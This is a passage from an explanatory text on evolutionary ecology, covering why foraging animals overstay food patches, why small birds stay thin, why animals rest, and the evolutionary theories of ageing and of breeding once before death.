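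The size of the error varied widely. In one starling experiment, 11 of 12 birds stayed exactly as long as predicted. Bluegill sunfish moving between patches in a pond stayed 4 to 157 per cent too long on average, depending on the amount of prey. In the berry example, a bird that overstayed by 157 per cent would lose about a fifth of its food intake, so the fact that small mistakes reduce intake only slightly doesn't explain errors that large.

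If animals were just imprecise, they would leave too early about as often as too late. Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something important and proposed that energy per minute is the wrong currency. Hungry animals and well-fed ones have different needs. Animals also have to avoid predators, and some look for mates while they feed.

To see what difference this makes, Nonacs simulated foragers that could starve or be eaten. Predators lay hidden in some patches, so the longer a forager had been in a patch without being attacked, the safer the patch was likely to be. Each move to a new patch carried a 5 per cent risk of death. Nonacs used a computer to calculate whether the forager should stay or leave, given each combination of its energy reserves, the prey left in the patch and how long it had been there.

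The best strategy nearly always involved staying longer than the theorem predicts. Foragers that followed the theorem achieved 21 per cent of the fitness of those that used the best strategy when only survival counted, 78 per cent when they were feeding young, and 45 per cent when they were looking for mates. In some other conditions, following the theorem worked well for one of these goals. When danger was low everywhere, for example, its followers achieved 97 per cent if they were looking for mates, but 75 per cent if only survival counted. Following it worked well for all three goals only when Nonacs made its assumptions true, by removing the danger of moving and making every patch equally risky at all times. Its followers then achieved between 91 and 99 per cent.

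An animal that keeps feeding in a nearly empty patch is getting food more slowly than it could, even though it may look greedy. In the simulation, it stays because the patch has proved safe.

The simulation shows that danger can make long stays worthwhile, but not that danger caused the long stays in the 19 studies. Nonacs acknowledges that most of those studies did not record how hungry the animals were or what predators they faced. Many took place in laboratories without predators, though laboratory animals might still have habits that suited their ancestors in the wild.

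### Overstaying where there is nothing to fear

A recent reanalysis of three experiments makes it harder to attribute all overstaying to predators. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) used data from two groups of people, 39 in one and 29 in the other, who collected milk or berries in computer games, and from eight rats that pressed a lever for sugar water. As the theorem predicts, people and rats stayed longer in rich patches, and longer in any given patch when the surroundings were poor. But they also overstayed in all three experiments, even though the people playing the games faced no predators.

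The same individual often left identical patches at quite different times, with a standard deviation typically between 20 and 50 per cent of the average stay. Scholey and colleagues reproduced this variation with a model in which falling rewards make leaving more likely but don't determine exactly when it happens. Foragers whose timing varies this much could benefit from aiming to leave a little late, for the same reason as in the berry example.

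Another possibility is that animals stay on to learn how good a patch is. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let four rats move between two arenas where food pellets arrived more and more slowly. They calculated that the best stay was 89 seconds when the wait between arenas was 5 seconds, and 147 seconds when it was 30. The rats stayed longer when the wait was longer, but too long in every condition.

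The rats overstayed more as they got to know the arenas, and in some conditions their later visits lasted nearly twice the optimal length. If they had been staying to learn, they should have overstayed less with experience. They also did not stay longer where the food supply was more erratic and so harder to learn about. This is good evidence against the learning explanation for these four rats. But Garcia and Wikenheiser note that in similar experiments mice, macaques and people shortened their visits with experience, so one explanation may not fit every species.

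Animals may also misjudge how fast the food is running out. In *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, animals responded to changes in distance and food supply in the direction the theorem predicts, but overstayed most where food declined fastest. A version of the theorem in which they underestimated the speed of the decline fitted their behaviour well.

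An experiment with pigeons also tested the direction of the theorem's prediction. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, hid 30 peas in each of two platforms, which stood either on the ground or 75 centimetres above it. When one platform was raised and the other was on the ground, a pigeon on the raised one was far less likely to leave at any given moment than a pigeon was when both were on the ground. This is what one would expect if birds stay longer after a journey that takes more effort. However, the theorem assumes many separate patches, and these birds went back and forth between two, so the experiment could not test the theorem's predictions of how long a bird stays.

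### Which foods to pass up

The other standard foraging model predicts an animal's diet. Suppose a lizard can eat beetles, which provide 60 joules each and take two minutes to catch and eat, or ants, which provide 10 joules each and take one minute. If the lizard finds a beetle after every two minutes of searching and eats nothing else, it gains 60 joules every four minutes, or 15 per minute. Stopping for an ant would provide only 10 joules per minute, so the lizard should walk past every ant it sees.

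If beetles are so rare that finding one takes ten minutes, a diet of beetles alone yields only 5 joules per minute, and the lizard should eat ants too. If finding a beetle takes less than four minutes, the lizard should ignore ants. The number of ants doesn't affect this choice, because it doesn't change whether eating one is worth a minute of the lizard's time.

Animals tend to choose the foods that yield the most energy for the time they take to handle. Russell Gray, who thought the foraging models were dismal failures, still found support for this in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies, though he dismissed the result as obvious. Thomas Schoener, an ecologist who helped found the field, replied that before the models existed, ecologists had mostly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

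The model's other predictions have a poorer record. Some studies have supported the claim that the abundance of the worse food doesn't matter, and others have contradicted it. The model also implies that the lizard should eat either every ant it meets or none, but animals consistently do something in between. Stephens argues that this failure is not very informative, because the all-or-nothing prediction disappears if an animal's choices vary even slightly.

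Stephens and Krebs reviewed 125 tests of the patch and diet models and found only 11 in which the results clearly matched the predicted numbers. About 64 per cent of the studies had not set out to test numerical predictions, but 11 is still a small share of the 45 or so that had. Stephens still thought the models were worth pursuing, but Pierce and Ollason argued against them in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (1987).

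By 1990 Stephens no longer defended the claim that animals maximise their rate of energy gain, only the looser claim that they prefer more food in less time. One reason was an experiment on yellow-eyed juncos, small American songbirds. Birds getting enough food preferred a feeding option that always gave the same amount, while birds running short preferred one that varied.

A bird that tries to avoid starving might well behave like this. If it needs 12 seeds to survive the night, it will die if it chooses a source that always gives 10, but it has an even chance of surviving if it chooses one that gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both sources average 10 seeds, so a bird that cared only about its average rate would have no preference. Garcia and Wikenheiser describe the later evidence for this idea as mixed.

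### Why small birds stay thin

Small birds in cold climates put on fat during the day and burn it at night to keep warm. They need a lot of fuel for their size. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, a review of research on the tit family, explains that a small body has more surface to lose heat through for each gram of heat-producing tissue. Winter days are also short, and food is scarce. Extra fat helps a bird survive a bad day, yet birds often carry less than they could.

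The standard explanation is that a fat bird is slower to escape from a hawk. The best amount of fat then depends on both the risk of starving and the risk of being caught. In the invented example below, a bird's chance of dying over the winter is roughly the sum of these two risks.

| Fat at dusk | Starves | Caught, few hawks | Caught, many hawks | Dies, few hawks | Dies, many hawks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
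| 1 g | 8% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 g | 3% | 2% | 6% | 5% | **9%** |
| 3 g | 1% | 3% | 9% | **4%** | 10% |
| 4 g | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

The bird should carry a reserve of three grams when there are few hawks and two grams when there are many. Four grams would protect it best against starvation but is never the best choice. The example leaves out breeding, so even a bird that only had to stay alive would do better with less than the largest possible reserve.

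Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins tested this explanation in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995), using records of British great tits since 1950, a period in which the number of sparrowhawks, their main predator, changed markedly. They found that the tits' weight changed with the number of sparrowhawks, and that individual tits had adjusted their own weight. Without the second finding, a fall in average weight could be explained by hawks catching the heaviest birds.

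*Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* links the birds' falling weights to climate change. Milder winters make starvation less likely, so birds should carry less fat even if the number of hawks stays the same. The climate and hawk explanations both fit the idea of a trade-off, but the effect of warmer winters makes it harder to tell from records in the wild how much of the change hawks caused.

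*Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* (2005) reports an experiment that varied only the perceived danger from predators. Researchers showed model sparrowhawks to wild great tits, which an automatic system identified and weighed through the day. If starvation were the only danger, a tit should fatten early in the day in case food runs out later. If extra weight also makes it harder to escape a predator, the tit should wait until nearer dusk. The tits that saw the models delayed their weight gain until later in the day.

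The explanation's weak point is the claim that a little extra weight makes a bird easier to catch. According to the same study, flight tests had failed to show that gaining less than 10 per cent in weight slows a bird's escape. *Mass-dependent predation and metabolic expenditure in wintering birds* (2001) uses a model to show that the energy used in carrying fat could by itself keep birds thin, though the model doesn't rule out a direct effect of weight on escape. A bird might grow more flight muscle to make up for extra weight, but it might then need to feed for longer to maintain the muscle, and so be exposed to hawks for longer.

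Nonacs's simulated foragers also kept their reserves below the maximum, even though fat did not make them easier to catch. Those that only had to survive kept about 38 units out of a possible 50, because filling up completely would have meant feeding when it was dangerous. Other modellers have disputed this kind of result, finding that animals hold back only if extra weight is itself a disadvantage. So hawks may keep tits thin by making feeding dangerous, even if fat tits are no easier to catch. The experiment with model hawks doesn't fully settle which explanation is right.

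The other risk in the trade-off is starvation. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* (2026) reports that snowfinches, which live high in the mountains, carry the most fat in the middle of winter, when food is scarcest and least predictable. Predators are probably rare at that height, though the study did not measure predation risk. Snowfinches therefore seem to build up larger reserves when the danger of starving increases.

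### Why animals rest so much

The marginal value theorem concerns how fast an animal gathers food while feeding, and doesn't predict when the animal will stop for the day. Illius, Tolkamp and Yearsley (2002) remark in *The evolution of the control of food intake* that researchers have rarely asked when an animal should stop feeding.

Schoener distinguished energy maximisers from time minimisers. An energy maximiser gains fitness from every extra bit of food, so it should feed for as long as it can. A time minimiser needs a certain amount and gains nothing from more, so it should get that amount quickly and do something else. Both may leave a berry bush at the same moment, but the energy maximiser then flies to the next bush, while the time minimiser goes to sleep.

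Many animals seem closer to time minimisers. *Predicting Herbivore Feeding Times* (Jeschke and Tollrian, 2005) cites a survey in which mammals spent an average of 61.5 per cent of the day resting or sleeping (222 species) and 30.5 per cent foraging (120 species). Rest may be useful in itself, and biologists still don't agree on what sleep is for, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that animals gather food whenever they can.

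A simple rule could produce this pattern. Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, modelled an animal that works like a thermostat. It starts looking for food when it is hungry and stops when it is full. For many combinations of activity and food supply, the animal spends less than half its time looking for food. The model does not optimise anything, but Nonacs and Dill deny that "satisficing", or settling for enough, is a testable alternative to optimality.

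Most animals can eat food faster than they can digest it, so how long they take to fill up depends on digestion. Jeschke and Tollrian proposed that the share of the day an animal spends eating should equal the time it takes to eat a given amount of food divided by the time it takes to digest it. A yellow-bellied marmot in Montana took 0.425 minutes to eat a gram of food and 3.4 minutes to digest it, so by this formula it should have spent 12.5 per cent of the day, or three hours, eating. It spent about three and a quarter hours.

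Across 19 species, from grasshoppers to bison, predictions differed from observations by an average of 27 minutes a day. Meat-eaters seem to fill up too. Jeschke's *When carnivores are "full and lazy"* compares how much 16 species of birds and mammals needed with how much they killed, and suggests that they ate their fill 88 per cent of the time on average.

These results suggest that many animals eat until they are full. They don't show that the animals could not have eaten more, because Jeschke and Tollrian's digestion times come from animals that were already eating as much as they wanted. Illius and colleagues describe an experiment in which female Nubian ibex, a kind of wild goat, could eat as much lucerne hay as they wanted. Those without young took in 10.8 megajoules of energy a day, while those producing milk took in 16.3 and held about twice as much food in their digestive tracts.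 Gut size had evidently not set a fixed limit on how much the ibex without young ate.

Illius and colleagues argue that animals often stop eating before they reach any physical limit because eating more can harm them. For example, searching for food can expose them to predators, and the food itself can contain toxins or parasites and wear down their teeth. Digesting more food may also damage cells and shorten life, though the researchers acknowledge that biologists had little evidence of how large this effect is. An animal near the end of its breeding life has fewer future offspring to lose, so it should risk more harm for the same meal.

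Spare time may also result from traits that suit the hardest part of the year. The biologist Edward O. Wilson called this the principle of stringency. An animal can't grow a larger gut for a single bad week, so one that can feed itself in a hard winter will have time left over in summer. Female willow flycatchers, for example, had an estimated twelve and a half spare hours a day before nesting and about five while building their nests. The researchers thought incubation was probably their hardest period.

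An idle animal can therefore be well adapted, and watching it on an easy day may reveal little about what limits it. The principle would be hard to test if biologists could always explain idleness by some hard time that nobody observed. But it implies that idle animals could work harder if they had to, and experiments support this. Both plant-eaters and meat-eaters forage longer or with more effort when food is scarce.

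### When storing and defending food pays

Hidden food is a reserve that a bird doesn't have to carry. Some tits store thousands of seeds in bark and moss, but others, including great tits, store none. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* emphasises how similar these species otherwise are. Cold winters with little food are therefore not enough to make a species hoard.

Hoarding food benefits an animal if the food will be worth much more later than now, if it keeps until then, and if the animal recovers enough of it. Suppose eating a seed in autumn would raise a well-fed bird's chance of surviving the winter by 0.01 percentage points, and eating the same seed in January would raise that chance by 0.1 points. If hiding seeds took no effort, the bird should store the seed as long as it has more than a one in ten chance of eating it in January.

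Theft can stop hoarding from spreading, even when every animal would benefit if they all hoarded. If ten birds share a wood and each is equally likely to find any hidden seed, the bird that hid a seed has a one in ten chance of getting it back. Each of the other nine has the same chance without the work of hiding it, so selection would favour birds that search for hidden seeds but never store any. Hoarding can spread if the bird that hid a seed is more likely than the others to find it, for instance because it remembers the hiding place.

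An animal can defend a territory to keep food it has not yet collected. Suppose a nectar-feeding bird needs eight hours a day to feed itself from flowers it shares with rivals, but only four if it has the flowers to itself. Ignoring the extra energy it burns in a chase, the bird gains by defending the flowers if driving off rivals takes less than four hours a day. If nectar is so plentiful that the bird needs only four hours even when sharing, it has no reason to fight over the flowers. If rivals are so numerous that chasing them takes five hours, it should give up the territory and share.

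A larger territory takes more effort to guard, but its owner can't eat any more in a day. Expanding it is worthwhile only if the owner can use the extra food, for instance by raising more young or storing it for later. In many conifer forests, each North American red squirrel defends a territory around its own pile of stored cones, which can stay edible for more than one winter.

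## Why do bodies age, if staying alive is useful?

An animal with enough food may gain nothing from more, but one that stays alive can usually breed again, so it is harder to see how more survival could stop being useful. Yet as most animals get older, they become less fertile and more likely to die in any given year, a decline biologists call senescence. In *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence* (1957), George Williams thought it remarkable that a body can build itself and then fail at the much simpler task of maintaining what it has built. Machines wear out too, but bodies constantly replace their own material. Human teeth wear down like any tool, and Williams was puzzled that new ones don't grow.

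In the nineteenth century the German biologist August Weismann proposed that selection had shortened life because worn-out individuals take places that healthy ones could use. This assumes that old individuals are already worn out, which is what Weismann was trying to explain. It also assumes that selection acts for the good of the species. An animal that outlives its neighbours will normally leave more young, so its type should spread even if this harms the species. According to *Integrating evolutionary theory into a framework for the mechanistic evaluation* (2026), most modern accounts treat ageing as a by-product, though some researchers still argue that selection favours limits on lifespan, for instance as a defence against pathogens.

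### Why selection weakens with age

The British zoologist Peter Medawar gave the first full version of the modern explanation in a lecture, *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952). He imagined a laboratory with 1,000 test tubes that randomly breaks a tenth of them each month and replaces them. The tubes don't become more fragile with age, but the stock will eventually contain fewer old tubes than new ones, with 100 in their first month, 90 in their second and 81 in their third. Fewer than one tube in 500 will last five years.

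Medawar then supposed that the tubes could reproduce and that a hereditary defect made them shatter at a certain age. A defect that took effect at one month would be catastrophic, but one that took effect at five years would barely reduce the number of offspring the tubes left, because nearly all of them would have broken by then anyway.

The same reasoning applies to animals. Suppose that in a stable population, 80 per cent of animals survive each year, whatever their age, and every survivor has the same number of young each year from age one. About 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) of an average newborn's lifetime reproduction then comes after age ten, and about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰) comes after age twenty. A gene that killed its bearers at twenty would therefore reduce their average lifetime reproduction by only about 1 per cent, while one that killed them before they bred would eliminate it.

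A twenty-year-old in this population is as healthy as a one-year-old and can expect as many future offspring. Selection on survival at twenty is weak only because few newborns reach that age.

In 1966 William Hamilton, who also worked out the sex ratios described earlier, put this into a general form. Let *l*(*x*) be the chance that a newborn survives to age *x*, and *m*(*x*) the number of young it has at that age. In a stable population, the strength of selection on survival at age *a* is proportional to

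the sum of *l*(*x*)*m*(*x*) over all ages *x* greater than *a*

which is the reproduction that a newborn can expect to do after age *a*. This sum stays the same until breeding begins and can only fall afterwards.

According to *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, Hamilton thought Medawar had confused the strength of selection with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of young that an animal of a given age can still expect. Reproductive value rises during childhood, because an animal that has survived its first dangerous months is more likely to breed than a newborn. But an animal leaves no young whether it dies in infancy or just before its first breeding season, so selection opposes both deaths equally. Williams had already made this point in 1957, and predicted that senescence would begin at sexual maturity.

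### Late harm, early benefit and the cost of repair

Biologists have proposed three main ways weaker selection could lead to ageing. The first, Medawar's, is that harmful mutations build up if they act late in life. New mutations keep arising, and selection removes them more slowly the less they reduce fitness. For a mutation that harms anyone with a single copy, the standard formula for its eventual frequency is the rate at which it arises divided by the amount it reduces fitness. In the population above, a mutation that kills at twenty should therefore be about nine times as common as one that kills at ten. An animal that carries many late-acting mutations will tend to deteriorate with age.

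Medawar's example was Huntington's disease, a fatal hereditary disorder of the nervous system. In the records he used, symptoms most often began between the ages of 35 and 39, by which time many patients would already have had children. He argued that selection should favour any gene that delays the symptoms, because people who fall ill later will on average have had more children. Selection would thus postpone the harm without removing it.

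Williams proposed that selection actively favours some of the genes responsible for ageing because they are useful earlier in life. This is the antagonistic pleiotropy theory, pleiotropy being the influence of one gene on several traits. Williams imagined a mutation that helps young bones to harden by taking up calcium but later hardens the arteries too. He gave a formula for the overall effect of such a gene:

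*W* = (1 + *m*₁*p*₁)(1 + *m*₂*p*₂)

Each *m* is the size of one effect, and each *p* is the share of lifetime reproduction that the effect can influence. Suppose a gene makes an animal 2 per cent more likely to reach breeding age but always kills it at twenty. Then *W* = (1 + 0.02 × 1)(1 − 1 × 0.0115), or about 1.008. Animals with the gene are nearly 1 per cent fitter than those without it, so the gene will tend to spread.

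Selection would then favour other genes that protected the arteries. This selection would weaken as the remaining harm shrank, so Williams doubted that it would ever remove the harm completely. He also noted that ageing makes itself worse, because once animals start to deteriorate, fewer of them reach later ages, and selection at those ages weakens further.

The third account is the disposable soma theory, which Thomas Kirkwood proposed in 1977. The soma is the body apart from the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. An animal has limited resources, and those it uses to repair its body aren't available for reproduction. In an invented example, an animal that put nothing into durability could have one offspring per season, and each season that its body is built to last reduces its offspring per season by 1 per cent of that maximum. Accidents and predators may still kill it at any time.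 The table shows the average number of offspring for an animal that has reached breeding age.

| Seasons the body can last | Young per season | Lifetime young if 80% survive each year | Lifetime young if 60% survive each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.19 | 2.19 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3.83 | **2.26** |
| 14 | 0.86 | **4.11** | 2.15 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 3.95 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

When 80 per cent of animals survive each year, the body that produces the most young lasts about 14 seasons. A body built to last 40 seasons would give the animal its best chance of a long life, but it would produce 27 per cent fewer young. Selection favours self-preservation here only while making the body last another season adds more young than it takes away.

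The three accounts can all be true at once. The last two involve a trade-off, and the disposable soma theory can explain why one gene would help early and harm late. But antagonistic pleiotropy doesn't require a shortage of resources, as the example of hardened arteries shows. *Ecological Perspectives on Aging* (2025) describes a newer developmental theory, in which processes that selection has tuned for early life continue in a form poorly suited to later life. Medawar's account differs most clearly from the other two. If ageing results only from late-acting harmful mutations, removing them would lengthen life without any loss to the young, whereas if it results from trade-offs, a longer life should usually come with some loss earlier on.

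### Do genes that help the young harm the old?

The biologist Michael Rose tested for such a trade-off in fruit flies. In some populations, each generation came from eggs that flies had laid at about two weeks old. In others, he used only eggs from much older flies, gradually raising the age to about ten weeks. Flies that died or became infertile before then left no descendants, so selection on late survival became much stronger. In results published in 1984, the late-breeding populations had evolved longer lives, and their females laid fewer eggs when young. The longer lives confirm that ageing responds to selection at late ages, which all three accounts predict. The drop in early egg-laying supports a trade-off, since getting rid of mutations that only do harm late in life should not have caused it.

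Laboratory studies of single genes also provide evidence for trade-offs. Williams knew of hardly any genes of the kind his theory needed. Austad and Hoffman report in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (2018) that biologists have since found hundreds of genes that lengthen an animal's life when experimenters increase, reduce or switch off their activity. They conclude that the trade-offs Williams proposed are common and may be universal. But an animal that lives longer in a laboratory might still leave fewer descendants in the wild if it matures slowly or breeds less.

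Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, looked for the same trade-off in people, using data on 276,406 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical research project. They took 583 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to reproductive traits, such as the age at which people first had sex or had a child. They estimated how likely people with different versions of each variant were to survive from age 40 to 76.

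Of these variants, 123 were significantly associated with survival. The version associated with more or earlier reproduction was associated with lower survival for 98 of them and higher survival for the other 25. When Long and Zhang repeated the analysis with 100 sets of random variants, an average of only 25 variants per set were associated with survival, split almost evenly between lower and higher survival.

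They also combined the variants into scores. Of the third of people genetically most inclined to have a first child early, an estimated 80.0 per cent survived to 76, compared with 83.9 per cent of the third least inclined. The pattern persisted among people with the same number of children, so the strain of raising more children can't fully explain it.

These ages fall mostly after people have finished having children, when late-acting harmful mutations could also reduce survival. To separate the explanations, Long and Zhang checked whether the variants had become more common among people born between 1940 and 1969. Of the 98 variants with opposite effects, 12 showed a significant rise in the version that favours reproduction and two showed a fall. Six of the rises and neither of the falls passed a further check for chance. This is some evidence that selection favoured those variants, as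 Williams's theory requires, though 25 years is only about one human generation.

Some of the variants may act through society as well as through the body. Long and Zhang suggest that a variant which reduces educational attainment might lead people to have more children and die younger. That would be a trade-off in modern Britain, but it would not help explain why flies age. *Response to genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans* (Austad and Hoffman, 2019) had already argued that human studies can rarely establish cause and effect because researchers can't experimentally alter people's genes. *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues, 2025) also links early puberty and early childbirth in women to faster ageing. The human results are consistent with the animal experiments, which remain the stronger evidence.

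Williams also predicted that many parts of the body would deteriorate together. If one organ failed much earlier than the rest, selection would act most strongly to preserve that organ, while the others could get worse with little effect on fitness. He concluded that researchers would never find a single cause of ageing. However, Tsui, Briga and colleagues (2026) report in *Asynchrony of ageing among traits in a wild bird population* that different traits of Seychelles warblers do not age in synchrony. This limits Williams's prediction but does not refute it, because he expected rates of decline to converge rather than match exactly.

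### Does a dangerous life make animals age faster?

Williams also predicted that animals with high adult death rates should age quickly. An animal that a predator will probably kill within a year or two gains little from a body that could last twenty. In the table above, when yearly survival falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the best body lasts eight seasons instead of 14. Biologists call deaths from outside causes such as predators and accidents extrinsic mortality.

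Birds live longer than mammals of the same size, and Williams thought this was because flight helps them escape predators. Of the 45 bird species outside the perching birds for which he had reliable records of maximum age, only the ostrich and the emu were flightless. Both were among the four with the shortest lives, although large animals usually live longer than small ones. Bats also fly, and some ringed bats had survived at least seven years, longer than the known maximum for other small mammals. *The evolution of ageing*, a 2024 review, reports that living in trees and having a protective shell are also associated with long life.

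Species differ in many ways, though, and some bats hibernate, which may also lengthen their lives. Comparisons within a species avoid some of this difficulty. Steven Austad studied Virginia opossums on an island off the coast of Georgia, where there were fewer predators than on the mainland. In a 1993 paper he reported that the island opossums aged more slowly, as Williams would have predicted. But an island can differ from the mainland in other ways too.

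In 2004 David Reznick and colleagues reported the opposite result for guppies from streams in Trinidad. They raised fish from different streams under the same laboratory conditions, so differences between them were likely to be inherited. Guppies whose ancestors had lived with many dangerous predators survived better and kept breeding longer than those from safer streams. Only their swimming deteriorated faster, so whether the prediction failed depends partly on which trait is measured. Williams, Day and colleagues noted in *The shaping of senescence in the wild* (2006) that biologists often described the prediction as well supported when the evidence was mixed.

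Theorists had meanwhile found a gap in the reasoning. *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) explains it with an imaginary mouse and bat. Each has five young every time it breeds. The mouse has a 20 per cent chance of surviving to its first breeding season, and then a 20 per cent chance of surviving to a second. For the bat, both chances are 60 per cent. In each species, one type dies of old age after breeding once and another can breed twice.

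| | Mouse | Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lifetime young, breeding once | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Expected lifetime young, breeding up to twice | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Gain in lifetime young | 20% | 60% |
| Yearly population growth, breeding once | × 1.00 | × 3.00 |
| Yearly population growth, breeding up to twice | × 1.17 | × 3.51 |
| Gain in yearly growth | 17% | 17% |

Selection for the longer life is equally strong in the bats and the mice, even though a second season adds three times as much to a bat's average number of lifetime young. The bats are multiplying rapidly, so a bat born a year later joins a much larger population and will have a smaller share of the descendants. A year's delay shrinks that share by a factor three times as large as in the mice, which exactly cancels the bats' better chance of living to breed again.

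No population can triple every year for long. What happens next depends on how crowding stops the growth, which biologists call density dependence. de Vries and colleagues simulated ten kinds of crowding. In each they put a type that ages in competition with one that doesn't age but has fewer young, and worked out how many young the ageless type needed in order to win. The results fell into three groups:

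- If crowding reduces births or makes it harder for the young to survive and find a place, higher extrinsic mortality favours faster ageing, as Williams predicted.
- If crowding lowers survival equally at all ages, extrinsic mortality has no effect on ageing.
- If crowding mainly kills adults or the old, higher extrinsic mortality favours slower ageing.

In the first case, crowding doesn't reduce adult survival, so a durable body keeps its value. The calculation with 8 and 14 seasons applies to this case, because comparing the number of young produced over a lifetime is correct only if crowding reduces everyone's reproduction in the same proportion. In the third case, more random deaths mean that crowding kills fewer of the old, so an individual with a durable body is more likely to live long enough to benefit from it.

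Jacob Moorad, Daniel Promislow and Jonathan Silvertown argued in 2019 that extrinsic mortality as such does not affect the evolution of ageing. Part of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. Suppose an experimenter regularly removes flies from a population, and the remaining flies, now less crowded, survive just enough better to offset the removals. Total mortality and the rate of ageing both stay the same. Moorad and colleagues count the improved survival as part of the effect of the removals, so on their approach the experiment shows that removals don't matter for ageing. One could also conclude that the experiment never raised mortality. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both views. *Extrinsic mortality can shape life-history traits, including senescence* (2018) argues that the calculations in which extrinsic mortality has no effect apply only to a narrow range of ecological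 conditions.

Williams's prediction can also fail if the danger depends on an animal's condition. When predators mainly catch weak or slow animals, selection favors those that stay fit. For example, salmon, which die after breeding once, deteriorate more slowly in populations where bears often catch fish that are already declining. Nematode worms evolved longer lives in an experiment where heat killed the frailer ones.

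Recent models support the narrower claim. *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging* (2025) reports that extrinsic mortality, or death from outside causes, affects the evolution of ageing only under certain kinds of density dependence or if the risk changes with age. *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age* (2026) finds the same cancellation as in the bats and mice when crowding acts by raising deaths from outside causes. It also finds stronger selection against ageing in shrinking populations, where young born later make up a larger share of the next generation.

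Biologists therefore need to know how crowding affects each age group before they can predict whether a dangerous life will speed up ageing. Most field studies have not measured this. The guppy researchers suggested explanations for their result, but there are still no data on how crowding affects older guppies. De Vries and colleagues suggest that Williams's pattern is common across species because crowding often harms the young most. They may be right, but biologists can't confirm this from the pattern alone, without measuring the effects of crowding separately.

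### Species that barely age

Hamilton thought his mathematics made senescence inevitable. In 2014 Owen Jones and colleagues compared how death rates and fertility change with age in 46 species, including vertebrates, invertebrates, plants and an alga. As *Aging is not a disease* (2026) summarises their results, death rates rose with age in some species, stayed level in others and fell in a few. Some species also became more fertile as they got older. The death rate of modern humans rose unusually steeply late in life, but even in humans the yearly chance of dying seems to level off at around 50 per cent after about age 110.

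Weaker selection at later ages makes ageing possible but doesn't guarantee it. A species may avoid ageing if repair takes few resources, or if few mutations do their harm late in life. Selection also weakens more slowly in animals that become more fertile with age. Williams mentioned carp, which keep growing after maturity and may eventually lay ten times as many eggs as they did at first. If fertility in the earlier example rose by 10 per cent a year, the share of lifetime reproduction that comes after age ten would rise from 11 to 28 per cent, and the share after age twenty from 1 to 8 per cent. Williams predicted that such species would age more slowly.

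Survival can also add to an animal's fitness after it has stopped producing young. Williams suggested that menopause evolved because pregnancy became more dangerous with age, so an older woman could leave more descendants by caring for the children she already had than by having more. Medawar similarly argued that a gene that inclined grandmothers to look after their grandchildren could spread, even though they had no more children themselves, because the grandchildren might carry copies of it.

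## When does selection favour dying for offspring or kin?

*Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), a teaching text, introduces its subject with the sockeye salmon, which hatches in an Alaskan stream, grows for several years in the ocean, then returns to the stream to spawn and die. Ageing is usually a slow decline, and selection does little to prevent its late stages. But the salmon dies right after it first breeds, when an animal that survived could still produce most of its offspring.

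Biologists call this pattern of breeding once and then dying semelparity. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, estimate that about 5,000 of the roughly one million named animal species, or 0.5 per cent, are semelparous. An explanation based on selection therefore has to account for both why these animals give up all later breeding and why so few others do.

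### One more offspring

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared an annual, which breeds once at the age of one and then dies, with a perennial that breeds every year and never dies. If all the young survive and we count only females, a perennial population in which each female has *B* daughters a year multiplies by *B* + 1 each year, because the mother survives along with her daughters. An annual population multiplies just as fast if each female has *B* + 1 daughters. Cole concluded that, for an annual species, becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*).

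A fish that lays 1,001 eggs and then dies could thus match an immortal rival that lays a thousand every year. Producing one extra egg seems to take far less effort than staying alive, so most species should be annuals. Most are not, which became known as Cole's paradox.

Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved it by giving adults and young different chances of survival. Let *c* be the chance that a newborn survives its first year and *p* the chance that an adult survives from one breeding season to the next. A population of annuals with *B*ₐ young each multiplies by *cB*ₐ every year. Perennials with *B*ₚ young each multiply by *cB*ₚ + *p*. The annuals grow faster if

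*B*ₐ − *B*ₚ > *p*/*c*

It takes 1/*c* newborns to replace one adult, so the fewer newborns survive, the more of them an annual needs to make up for its own death. The table shows how many young each type must have to keep its numbers steady.

| Adult survival | Juvenile survival | Young per year, perennial | Young, annual | Extra young needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
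| 0.05 | 0.01 | 95 | 100 | 5 |

Cole's answer of one extra offspring is correct whenever adults and young survive equally well. A danger that halves both survival rates doesn't change the answer, for the same reason that a longer life was worth no more to the bats than to the mice in the last section. But adults usually survive much better than newborns. In the second row, an animal that dies after breeding must have five times as many young as one that lives on, which few animals could do.

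In the third row, adults rarely live to breed again even if they hold back some effort when they breed. They lose little by giving up that chance, so about 5 per cent more young are enough to make up for it. Charnov and Schaffer's model therefore predicts semelparity where something outside the animal's control kills most adults after they breed. Later models that add crowding, movement and changing environments make more complicated predictions.

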